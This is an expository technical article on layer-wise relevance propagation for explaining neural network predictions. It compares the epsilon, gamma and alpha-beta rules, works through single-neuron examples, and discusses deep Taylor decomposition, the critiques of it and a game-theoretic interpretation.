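# Choosing propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: the alpha-beta rule, the epsilon rule and negative relevance

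## What LRP computes and what a propagation rule decides

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. For example, when a network scores a photograph for the class "rooster", LRP divides that score among the pixels, and each pixel's share is its relevance. The relevances can be plotted in colour over the photograph as a heatmap. People use such heatmaps mainly to check that a model relies on the right part of its input. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning image classifier that turned out to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the picture.

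At every layer of the network, LRP uses a formula called a propagation rule to split each neuron's relevance among its inputs. The user chooses from several such rules, which can produce very different heatmaps from the same network and photograph.

### The forward pass

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron takes the activations (the output numbers) of the layer below, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the products together with a learned constant, the bias. In the networks that matter most here, the neuron then replaces a negative sum by zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a neuron $k$ with inputs $j$:

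$$z_k=\sum_j a_j w_{jk}+b_k,\qquad a_k=\max(0,z_k)$$

The product $a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to neuron $k$. Since ReLU activations are never negative, a contribution inside the network has the sign of its weight. We write $P_k$ for the sum of the neuron's positive contributions and $N_k$ for the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. Without a bias, $z_k=P_k-N_k$.

The top layer outputs one score per class, called the logit, which the softmax function then turns into a probability. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, works through a small network for handwritten digits, with 784 pixel inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. For one image of a "2", the class scores are 49.1 for "2", 8.9 for "3" and 3.6 for "1". Explaining the prediction "2" means showing where the score of 49.1 came from.

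### The backward pass

LRP starts at the output layer, where the neuron being explained receives its own logit as relevance and all other outputs receive zero. This neuron usually represents the class with the highest score, but Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the true label when the network got the answer wrong, or from any other class whose evidence one wants to see.

Each neuron $k$ then splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j\leftarrow k}$, one for each of its inputs. A neuron in the lower layer adds up the messages that arrive from all the neurons it feeds:

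$$R_j=\sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

The same two steps repeat layer by layer down to the pixels. The procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass through the network.

The main constraint on the messages is conservation. Each neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, $\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k$, so the relevance in every layer sums to the same total, the logit. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing in equals the current flowing out, both at each node and overall.

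Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, PLOS ONE) introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy. It gives an example in which conservation isn't enough. A linear classifier adds up one term per feature, and its score is shared out in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares sum to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count against it, which is implausible for most classification problems. Bach and colleagues wanted positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the open top of a "4" gets negative relevance in the explanation of the score for "9",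 because a "9" would have a stroke there.

### Rules for the hidden layers

**LRP-0**, also called the z-rule, is the basic rule. It shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

The rule is meant to mirror the forward computation as directly as possible. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's overall sum, the relevance it receives from that neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's own relevance.

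The **epsilon rule** adds a small term to the denominator, with the same sign as the neuron's sum:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

Bach and colleagues introduced the epsilon rule because LRP-0 messages can grow without bound when $z_k$ is close to zero. However, the added $\varepsilon$ term absorbs relevance, and it absorbs nearly all of it if $\varepsilon$ is very large.

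The **alpha-beta rule**, from the same paper, treats the two kinds of contribution separately, so that the denominators no longer involve a difference that might vanish:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{P_k}-\beta\,\frac{|(a_j w_{jk})^-|}{N_k}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1,\ \beta\ge 0$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps the positive part of a number and $(\cdot)^-$ the negative part. The rule lets the user set how much weight negative contributions get. One common setting, α1β0 (alpha 1, beta 0, also called the z-plus rule), ignores negative contributions. The other, α2β1, distributes twice each neuron's relevance over the positive contributions and subtracts an amount equal to its relevance over the negative ones.

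The **gamma rule** came later, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It enlarges positive contributions before sharing:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik}+\gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

The point is to favour positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. At $\gamma=0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches α1β0.

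A single-neuron example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a neuron with no bias holds one unit of relevance and its three inputs contribute +6, +2 and −6, so that $P=8$, $N=6$ and the sum is 2.

| Rule | Input contributing +6 | Input contributing +2 | Input contributing −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |
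| α2β1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| α1β0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

In all five rows, the first of the two helpful inputs gets three times as much relevance as the second. The third input is as important as the first in some rows and has no importance in the others. The scale also differs between rows. LRP-0 turns one unit of relevance into four positive units and three negative ones, and the layers below then have to pass on all seven.

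In code, LRP-0, epsilon and gamma are variants of one procedure, which Montavon sets out in four steps. The first step recomputes each neuron's sum, with the weights modified as the rule requires and the small term added. The second divides the neuron's relevance by that sum. The third carries the quotients back through the same modified weights, and the fourth multiplies what arrives at each input by that input's activation. For convolutional layers, the first and third steps are an ordinary forward pass and gradient computation, so existing software can perform them.

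Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations into one, also need a propagation rule. Bach and colleagues send all the relevance of a max-pooling unit to its largest input. Montavon replaces max-pooling with average pooling in the backward pass, so the layer is linear and the usual rules apply.

### What biases do to conservation

The table assumed a bias of zero. With LRP-0 and a bias $b_k$, the messages from a neuron sum to

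$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k}=R_k\left(1-\frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

If the example neuron has a bias of +2, its sum rises to 4 and the three messages become 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. They total 0.5, because the bias absorbs the other half of the neuron's relevance. With a bias of −1, the sum falls to 1 and the messages total 2, which is more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues note that one can redistribute the missing relevance to the inputs if necessary, but many users accept that conservation is approximate.

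Whether the alpha-beta rule leaks relevance in this way depends on which formula is used. Bach and colleagues include the bias among the positive or negative contributions in the denominators, so the bias receives a share of the relevance. Montavon and colleagues leave it out, and their sample code for α1β0 sets it to zero. In their version, a neuron passes on all its relevance if it has at least one positive contribution (for α2β1, at least one of each sign). Two programs offering "α1β0" can therefore give different relevance totals for the same network.

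### Rules for the input layer

The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that inputs are never negative. This holds inside a ReLU network but fails at the first layer, where preprocessing often rescales pixels so that, for instance, black is −1 and white is +1. There are three other rules for this layer.

The **flat rule** ignores both weights and pixel values, and gives each of a neuron's $n$ inputs the same share:

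$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{1}{n}\,R_j$$

It makes a heatmap coarser on purpose, showing which region mattered and leaving out the detail within it.

The **w-squared rule** shares relevance by the squared weights and suits inputs that can take any real value:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j$$

The **z-B rule** is for inputs with known limits, such as pixels. If pixel $i$ has the value $x_i$ and must lie between $l_i$ and $h_i$, then

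$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad q_{ij}=\begin{cases}(x_i-l_i)\,w_{ij} & \text{if } w_{ij}\ge 0\\ (x_i-h_i)\,w_{ij} & \text{if } w_{ij}<0\end{cases}$$

Papers usually combine the two cases into one longer expression, using the positive and negative parts of the weight. In both cases, $q_{ij}$ measures how far the pixel is from the permitted value that would have contributed least to the neuron, scaled by the size of the weight. It can't be negative, so this layer never flips the sign of the relevance that reaches it. A black pixel can also receive relevance for being black, which matters for digits, where empty space is often part of the evidence. The w-squared and z-B rules both come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that treats each backward step as a Taylor expansion of one neuron.

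### One rule, three notations

Papers write the alpha-beta rule in at least three ways. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so the setting α2β1 appears in their figures as α = 2, β = −1. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, keep that form and mostly report alpha alone. Montavon and colleagues, like Samek and colleagues, use a minus sign and require α − β = 1. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) omits alpha and uses the coefficients (1 + β) and β, so α2β1 is written as β = 1.

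The original form also allows α = β = ½, which Bach and colleagues use as an example. Under that setting, inputs that lowered the neuron's activation receive positive relevance whenever the neuron's own relevance is positive. The newer form rules this out by requiring β ≥ 0. All alpha and beta values from here on follow α − β = 1.

Bach and colleagues give epsilon as an absolute number, 0.01 or 100, while Montavon sets it to a fraction of the typical size of the sums in the layer, for example 0.1 times their root mean square. An epsilon of 0.1 may therefore be negligible under one convention and substantial under the other.

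### From one rule to a choice of rules

The 2015 algorithm applies either the epsilon or the alpha-beta formula, as chosen by the user, to each layer from top to bottom. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recount that early applications also used a single rule for the whole network. This was the obvious choice because Bach and colleagues had left the rule to the user's judgement, their constraints did not single out particular layers, and LRP-0 and epsilon gave good results when applied to every layer of a shallow network.

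They already saw that the choice of rule mattered, though. On a network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they compared ε = 0.01, ε = 100 and α2β1. The small epsilon gave the finest-grained heatmaps and the most negative relevance. The large epsilon gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance, and the α2β1 heatmaps were mostly positive. They explained the effect of epsilon but called their explanation a qualitative argument, checked on a small number of images. The differences became a problem in deeper networks, where LRP-0 and epsilon heatmaps turned noisy, while alpha-beta heatmaps stayed clean but looked much the same whichever class was being explained. Practitioners began to combine rules within one network, which is called a composite.

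To say that one heatmap is better than another, one needs criteria. Three recur in the literature.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues, who call it continuity, measure it by the worst case over pairs of inputs:

$$\max_{x\neq x'}\frac{\lVert R(x)-R(x')\rVert_1}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the whole list of relevances for input $x$, and a low value is good. The term also covers numerical blow-ups. If the example neuron's relevance stays at 1 while its third contribution moves from −6 to −7.8, the sum drops from 2 to 0.2 and the LRP-0 message to the first input rises from 3 to 30. Under α1β0 the message stays at 0.75. How often a neuron in a real network keeps much relevance while its sum shrinks depends on the layers above.

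*Selectivity* is how strongly an explanation concentrates relevance on the features whose removal changes the output most. The usual test is pixel-flipping, which removes features one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the output score after each removal. The faster the score falls, the more selective the explanation, and the area under the score curve summarizes this in one number. The result depends to some extent on how the experimenter chooses to remove features. Bach and colleagues multiplied pixels by −1, whereas Montavon and colleagues blacked out patches of four by four pixels.

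*Class sensitivity* is how much the explanation for an input changes with the class being explained. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use a picture that contains both a Bernese mountain dog and a cat, and start one backward pass from each class's logit. If the two heatmaps are the same, they can hardly explain why the network scored the picture as a dog.

These criteria can conflict. An explanation that gave every pixel the same fixed relevance for every image would be stable but worthless by the other two criteria. So there is little reason to expect one rule to be best in every case, and a statement that someone "used LRP" is incomplete without the rules and their settings. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue similarly in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution method's results are meaningful only relative to the five mathematical choices that define it, one of which is the conservation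 rule. For LRP, the practical choices are which rule to use at each layer and whether to allow negative relevance.

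## What the algebra of the two rules shows

Both choices are about how a rule treats a neuron's negative contributions. The arithmetic of a single neuron shows most of the difference between the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. A little more algebra relates LRP-0 to the gradient and α1β0 to a Taylor expansion.

### One neuron worked by hand

Suppose a neuron with no bias has 2 units of relevance, and its three inputs contribute +3, +1 and −2. The positive contributions total $P=4$, the negative ones have a total magnitude of $N=2$, and the sum of all three is 2. The neuron's relevance equals its sum, just as a logit's does at the start of the backward pass.

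| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| α2β1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| α1β0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The epsilon rule shrinks all three LRP-0 messages by a fifth and absorbs 0.4 units of relevance. LRP-0 and α2β1 give identical messages, but only because of the numbers chosen. Their messages differ when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the third input contributes −3.9 and the neuron holds 1 unit of relevance. $P$ stays at 4, $N$ becomes 3.9 and the sum is 0.1.

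| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing +1 | Input contributing −3.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 30 | 10 | −39 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | 5 | −19.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.46 | 0.49 | −0.95 | 1 |
| α2β1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| α1β0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

LRP-0 now distributes one unit of relevance as 40 positive units and 39 negative ones. Setting epsilon equal to the sum halves these messages, but it still leaves 20 positive units and absorbs half the neuron's relevance. The alpha-beta messages per unit of relevance are the same as in the first table.

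### The alpha hidden in LRP-0

The reason becomes clear if one writes LRP-0 in the form of the alpha-beta rule. For an input with a positive contribution, multiply and divide the message by $P_k$:

$$\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{P_k-N_k}\,R_k=\frac{P_k}{P_k-N_k}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{P_k}\,R_k$$

The second fraction is the input's share of the positive contributions, which is what the alpha-beta rule uses. The first fraction plays the part of alpha. The same step for a negative contribution gives beta:

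$$\alpha_k=\frac{P_k}{P_k-N_k},\qquad \beta_k=\frac{N_k}{P_k-N_k},\qquad \alpha_k-\beta_k=1$$

LRP-0 is therefore an alpha-beta rule whose alpha depends on the data and can differ at every neuron. If a neuron has no negative contributions, its alpha is 1 and LRP-0 is the same as α1β0. If $N$ is half of $P$, alpha is 2, which is why two rows of the first table agree. Alpha is 10 at $N=0.9P$ and 40 in the second table, and it grows without limit as $N$ approaches $P$.

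The other rules fit the same scheme. For a neuron with a positive sum and no bias:

| Rule | Effective alpha | Effective beta |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $P/(P-N)$ | $N/(P-N)$ |
| Epsilon | $P/(P-N+\varepsilon)$ | $N/(P-N+\varepsilon)$ |
| Gamma | $(1+\gamma)P/((1+\gamma)P-N)$ | $N/((1+\gamma)P-N)$ |
| Alpha-beta | α, fixed in advance | β, fixed in advance |

Epsilon limits alpha to at most $P/\varepsilon$. To lower that limit to about 2, epsilon would have to be about half of $P$, and it would also absorb much of the relevance of ordinary neurons. Epsilon also reduces alpha minus beta from 1 to $(P-N)/(P-N+\varepsilon)$, which is the fraction of the neuron's relevance that is passed on.

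Gamma limits alpha without absorbing relevance. As long as $N$ is below $P$, the effective alpha stays below $1+1/\gamma$. This ceiling is 2 with γ = 1, so the rule is never more extreme than α2β1. The ceiling rises to 11 with γ = 0.1 and to 101 with γ = 0.01, which gives hardly any protection. A positive bias can remove the ceiling, because it can keep a neuron active when $N$ exceeds $P$. For example, a neuron with $P=4$, $N=5$ and a bias of +2 has a sum of 1, so it is active. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is $1.25\times4-5=0$ with γ = 0.25. For such a neuron, gamma has to exceed $N/P-1$ by a comfortable margin.

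### What a fixed alpha costs

A rule with a fixed alpha distributes the same amount of negative relevance regardless of the size of the negative contributions. Suppose the contributions are +3, +1 and −0.01, and the neuron holds 1 unit of relevance. LRP-0 gives the third input −0.0025, which reflects its tiny effect. α2β1 gives it −1, the same as it would for a contribution of −3.9. In absolute terms, this is twice the relevance that α2β1 gives the input contributing +1.

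If the third contribution is exactly zero, the neuron has no negative contributions over which to spread the −1, so the beta term drops out and the messages are 1.5 and 0.5. They add up to 2, twice the neuron's relevance. In general, α2β1 doubles the relevance of any neuron with $N=0$. Montavon and colleagues suggest adding small stabilising terms to the two denominators to avoid division by zero, but these terms don't restore the missing −1.

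Neurons without negative contributions are rare in a fully connected layer, where each neuron has hundreds of weights of both signs. But in an average-pooling layer every weight is positive, so $N$ is zero everywhere. Applying α2β1 to five such layers would multiply the total relevance by 32. Using α1β0 at any neuron without negative contributions prevents this. Comparing the sum of relevances before and after each layer is a worthwhile test of whether a given program does so.

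Fixing alpha at 2 also doesn't stop absolute relevance from growing with depth. Each unit of relevance that enters a neuron leaves as two positive units and one negative unit, or three in absolute terms. Over ten layers, the absolute total could grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, though messages of opposite sign partly cancel when they reach the same neuron. Only α1β0 keeps the absolute total constant.

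### LRP-0 is gradient times input

The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. The explanation method called gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient. In a ReLU network, it gives exactly the same result as LRP-0. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved this first, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave a proof by induction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to other activation functions.

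The claim is that for every neuron $j$, at every layer of a bias-free ReLU network, LRP-0 gives

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

where $f$ is the logit being explained. At the output this is true because the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all neurons $k$ of one layer. An inactive neuron has $a_k=0$, so it has no relevance to pass on. An active neuron has $a_k=z_k$, so its sum cancels out of the message:

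$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\cdot z_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

Adding up the messages that reach neuron $j$ gives

$$R_j=a_j\sum_{k\ \text{active}}w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The last step uses the chain rule and the fact that the derivative of a ReLU is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and so on to the inputs.

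A small network with inputs $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ and two hidden ReLU neurons serves as a check. The first neuron computes $2x_1-x_2=3$ and the second computes $-x_1+3x_2=1$. The output is the first neuron's activation minus the second's, so $f=2$. Both neurons are active, so $f=3x_1-4x_2$, and the gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −4.

| Method | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Total |
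|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| α2β1 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| α1β0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

LRP-0 gives $x_1$ 6 units of relevance, 4 of them through the first hidden neuron. The other 2 come through the second neuron, which lowers the score. They are positive because $x_1$ reduces that neuron's activation. α1β0 sends no relevance to the second neuron and none to $x_2$, although raising $x_2$ by a tenth would lower the score by 0.4.

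The proof changes how the near-cancellation table should be read. As a neuron's sum approaches zero, the effective alpha of LRP-0 grows without bound, but the neuron's relevance shrinks along with the sum. In the full backward pass, a neuron with a sum of 0.1 holds one unit of relevance only if the gradient at that neuron is 10. With a gradient of 1, it would hold 0.1, and the messages would equal its contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that computing gradient times input directly avoids the numerical problem that led Bach and colleagues to introduce epsilon.

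Large messages with opposite signs still accumulate, and they still bring the noise of gradients in deep networks. LRP-0 does describe the function faithfully in one sense. A ReLU network acts as one linear function for a given input, and Kindermans and colleagues observe that LRP-0 divides up exactly that function's output.

The equality also holds in networks with biases, provided the denominator includes the bias so that it equals $z_k$.

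The gradient can miss the effect of an inactive neuron, and so can every rule in the table. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network whose output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the inputs switch off a ReLU. Both inputs have a gradient of zero at that point. LRP-0, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta all multiply by the activation, so they give an inactive neuron no relevance, however much its inactivity affected the output. To detect such effects, their follow-up paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

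### What a small epsilon changes

Ancona and colleagues neglect epsilon in their proof, but their sample code shows where it enters. It runs an ordinary gradient computation and replaces the derivative of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input plus epsilon. For an active ReLU that means replacing 1 with

$$\frac{z_k}{z_k+\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose sum is 2 passes on 95% of what it would under LRP-0, and a neuron whose sum is 0.1 passes on half. The epsilon rule is therefore gradient times input with smaller contributions from weakly active neurons. The factors multiply along each path from output to input, so a path through ten neurons with a sum of 2 each keeps about 61% of what it would under LRP-0. An epsilon that looks negligible at one layer may therefore matter in a deep network.

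Epsilon also smooths the change when a neuron switches on. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as the sum crosses zero, so LRP-0 messages appear at full size. Under the epsilon rule, the factor starts at zero and rises continuously, but a very small epsilon makes the rise so steep that it is hard to tell from a jump.

The link to the gradient holds only for certain activation functions. Ancona and colleagues show that for ReLU and tanh, the ratio of output to input equals the average slope between zero and the current sum, so it stays moderate. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero, so only epsilon limits the ratio there. In their tests on handwritten digits, the epsilon rule failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, where LRP can divide by a sum near zero, and it concentrated relevance on a few pixels. For similar reasons, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with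 the Package innsight* (2023) treats LRP separately from the gradient methods.

### Deriving α1β0 from a Taylor expansion

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, set out to derive them instead. Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at some other point $\tilde x$:

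$$f(x)\approx f(\tilde x)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_i-\tilde x_i)$$

If $f(\tilde x)=0$, the point is a root, and the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. A good root for a picture of a building would be the same picture without the building. Finding such a root for a deep network is a hard optimisation problem. In a bias-free ReLU network, the easiest root to find is an input shrunk almost to zero, which again gives gradient times input.

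Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by making a separate expansion at each neuron. The derivation has four steps.

1. Assume that the relevance of neuron $k$ is its activation times a factor, $R_k=a_k c_k$, and that $c_k$ is positive and constant. The relevance is then itself a ReLU function of the inputs:

$$R_k=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk}c_k+b_k c_k\Big)$$

2. Choose a root. Keep the inputs with negative weights as they are, and turn down all inputs with positive weights by the same proportion $t$ until the sum reaches zero. This requires $(1-t)P_k-N_k+b_k=0$, so $t=z_k/P_k$. If the bias is zero or negative, $t$ can't exceed 1, and the root is reached before any activation becomes negative. A bias larger than $N_k$ would leave the sum positive even with all the positive contributions gone.

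3. Read off the Taylor terms. The slope for input $j$ is $w_{jk}c_k$. The distance to the root is $t\,a_j$ for an input with a positive weight and zero for the others. Hence

$$R_{j\leftarrow k}=w_{jk}^+c_k\cdot\frac{z_k}{P_k}\,a_j=\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{P_k}\,R_k$$

This is α1β0.

4. Check that the next layer down has the same form. Adding up the messages gives $R_j=a_jc_j$ with

$$c_j=\sum_k w_{jk}^+\,\frac{z_k}{P_k}\,c_k$$

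This factor is positive. It depends on $a_j$ through the sums $z_k$ and $P_k$, but the derivation treats it as approximately constant because each activation is only one of many terms in those sums. The same steps can then be repeated one layer lower.

The slope at the root needs care because a ReLU has a kink where its sum is zero. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, stop the search just before the kink, where the neuron is still barely active.

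For the neuron with contributions +3, +1 and −2, the recipe gives $t=\tfrac12$. The positive contributions fall to 1.5 and 0.5, the negative one stays at −2, and the sum is zero. The amounts removed, 1.5 and 0.5, are the α1β0 messages in the first table. Other roots produce the other rows. Setting all inputs to zero removes 3, 1 and −2, which are the LRP-0 messages. Reducing the positive contributions twice as fast as the negative one brings the sum to zero when the positive ones have lost two thirds and the negative one a third. The messages are then 2, 0.67 and −0.67, the row for γ = 1.

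α1β0 produces no negative relevance because of the choice to leave the inhibiting inputs unchanged. The 2015 paper defines a consistent heatmap as one that conserves relevance and contains no negative values, and acknowledges that the second requirement assumes a model free of contradictory evidence. α2β1 also has a root, but it produces negative messages that violate the assumption of a positive factor in the next layer, so the derivation can't continue.

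The method is also used on networks that its formal guarantees don't cover. The proof of consistency applies to a network with one layer of ReLU neurons whose outputs are added together. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, such a network, with 400 hidden neurons, was trained to output 100 when a digit from 0 to 3 was present. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root lost or added 24.5 units of relevance on average. The deep Taylor versions, with the w-squared or z-B rule at the pixels, lost none. For deeper networks, the paper relies on the factor being approximately constant, or on training a small extra model for each neuron to predict its relevance.

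### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Many later papers cited this theory as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that it doesn't justify that trust. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function within each one. A first-order expansion is exact if its root lies in the same region as the input, but its error has no bound if the root lies in another. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't widen the choice of roots, since the root for a layer must stay in the linear region of the part of the network above it.

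They then consider two cases. If the root stays the same for all nearby inputs, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to

$$R(x)=R(\tilde x)+\nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication input by input. This is gradient times input again, measured from $\tilde x$. The theory was meant to yield something steadier than the gradient, and in this case it doesn't. If the root moves with the input, as it does for α1β0, the way it moves enters the formula for the relevance one layer down. Since the theory places almost no limits on that movement, a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation at all. α1β0 is then one product of the theory among countless others, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it.

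Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules keep their roots in the same region as the input. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons, with random weights and non-positive biases, and computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs. If a root lies in the same region as the input, the gradients at the two points must be equal. LRP-0, gamma, w-squared and α1β0 each produced some roots that failed this test. Some roots left the network's output unchanged, so they can't have explained it. A tiny, untrained network is enough to refute the general claim that these rules keep their roots in the input's region, but it doesn't show how often the roots fail in practice. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

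They also criticize the condition on biases. The 2015 paper says that non-positive biases make the origin a root. If every bias is −1, the network's output at the origin is zero, but so is its gradient, so an expansion there assigns no relevance to any input. This weakens the case for α1β0 less than it may seem, because the derivation above uses a different root, at the edge of the region where the neuron is active.

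The assumption of a constant factor is more open to doubt. If $c_k$ is held fixed, the expansion of a single neuron is exact. But the root can be far away. In the worked example, moving to the root removes half of every positive contribution, and a change that large will usually alter the relevance coming down from the layers above. Even small changes can matter. In the near-cancellation example, raising the first contribution from 3 to 3.1 nearly doubles $z/P$, from 0.025 to 0.049, and the lower layer's factor contains that ratio. Averaging over many neurons may dilute such swings, as suggested in the work that proposed the theory, but that work gives no bound on them.

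Montavon and colleagues, who introduced deep Taylor decomposition, do not appear to have published a reply. Their derivations call the factor only "approximately constant", and their 2017 review advises training networks with zero or negative biases so that the theory fits better. Neither point answers the objection that the choice of root is free.

In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues proposed a way to restrict that choice. They model the data as a signal plus distracting variation, and the root should be the input with the signal removed. Placing the root at zero, as LRP-0 does, therefore amounts to treating the whole input as signal. They instead estimate the signal's direction from training data. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, the LRP-0 heatmaps were crisp without noise but deteriorated as noise increased, while the heatmaps from the estimated direction changed much less.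 This method uses data to determine the root, but the resulting rule is not one of the standard ones.

If the objection is right, α1β0 loses a justification but none of its arithmetic.

### The backward pass as a game

A newer account doesn't use root points. The excitation backprop method had already given α1β0 a probabilistic interpretation, in which a walker starts at the output and moves down the network, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share of the positive contributions. A neuron's relevance is the output score times the probability that the walker passes through it. This interpretation fails when negative contributions are included, because probabilities can't be negative.

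*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) solves that problem by adding a second player. The walk again starts at the output, and at each active neuron it continues into either the positive or the negative contributions. Each time the walk crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. In the small network above, the path from the output through the second hidden neuron to $x_1$ crosses two negative weights, so it ends with the player who started and counts in favour of the score.

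Each player gains from reaching inputs with a high payoff and from keeping the choice random. The best strategy is to choose input $j$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_j/\tau)$, where $Q_j$ is the value of moving there and the temperature $\tau$ sets the weight given to randomness. The values are logarithms of contributions, so at $\tau=1$ the exponential undoes the logarithm and the probabilities are the shares $a_jw_{jk}/P_k$ or, among the negative contributions, $|a_jw_{jk}|/N_k$. For the neuron with contributions +3, +1 and −2, a walk into the positive side goes to the first input with probability 3/4.

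Alpha and beta weight the two kinds of branch. The paper proves that relevance under the alpha-beta rule equals the score times the difference between one player's weighted visits and the other's. The result covers every setting of the rule in ReLU networks, including those with negative relevance, which deep Taylor decomposition had left open. A related game without randomness yields the gradient, and through it LRP-0.

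The stabiliser in the alpha-beta denominators can also be interpreted as an option to end the walk early, with a payoff of $\log\varepsilon$. With $P=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a walk into the positive side ends there one time in nine. When $P$ is only 0.5, it ends there half the time, so relevance is lost mostly where the evidence is weak. The epsilon rule is similar, but it adds its term to the difference $P-N$ and so absorbs the most relevance where strong contributions cancel.

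The game gives negative relevance stronger theoretical support, since α2β1 can now be derived just as α1β0 can, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Alpha and beta are weights that the user sets, and $\tau=1$ is the value that yields the known rule. The paper describes its results as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" and accepts that other games can be defined on the same network. Sixt and Landgraf's complaint about roots applies here in a milder form. The mathematics reproduces a rule once someone has picked it, so the reasons for picking it have to come from how the explanations behave.

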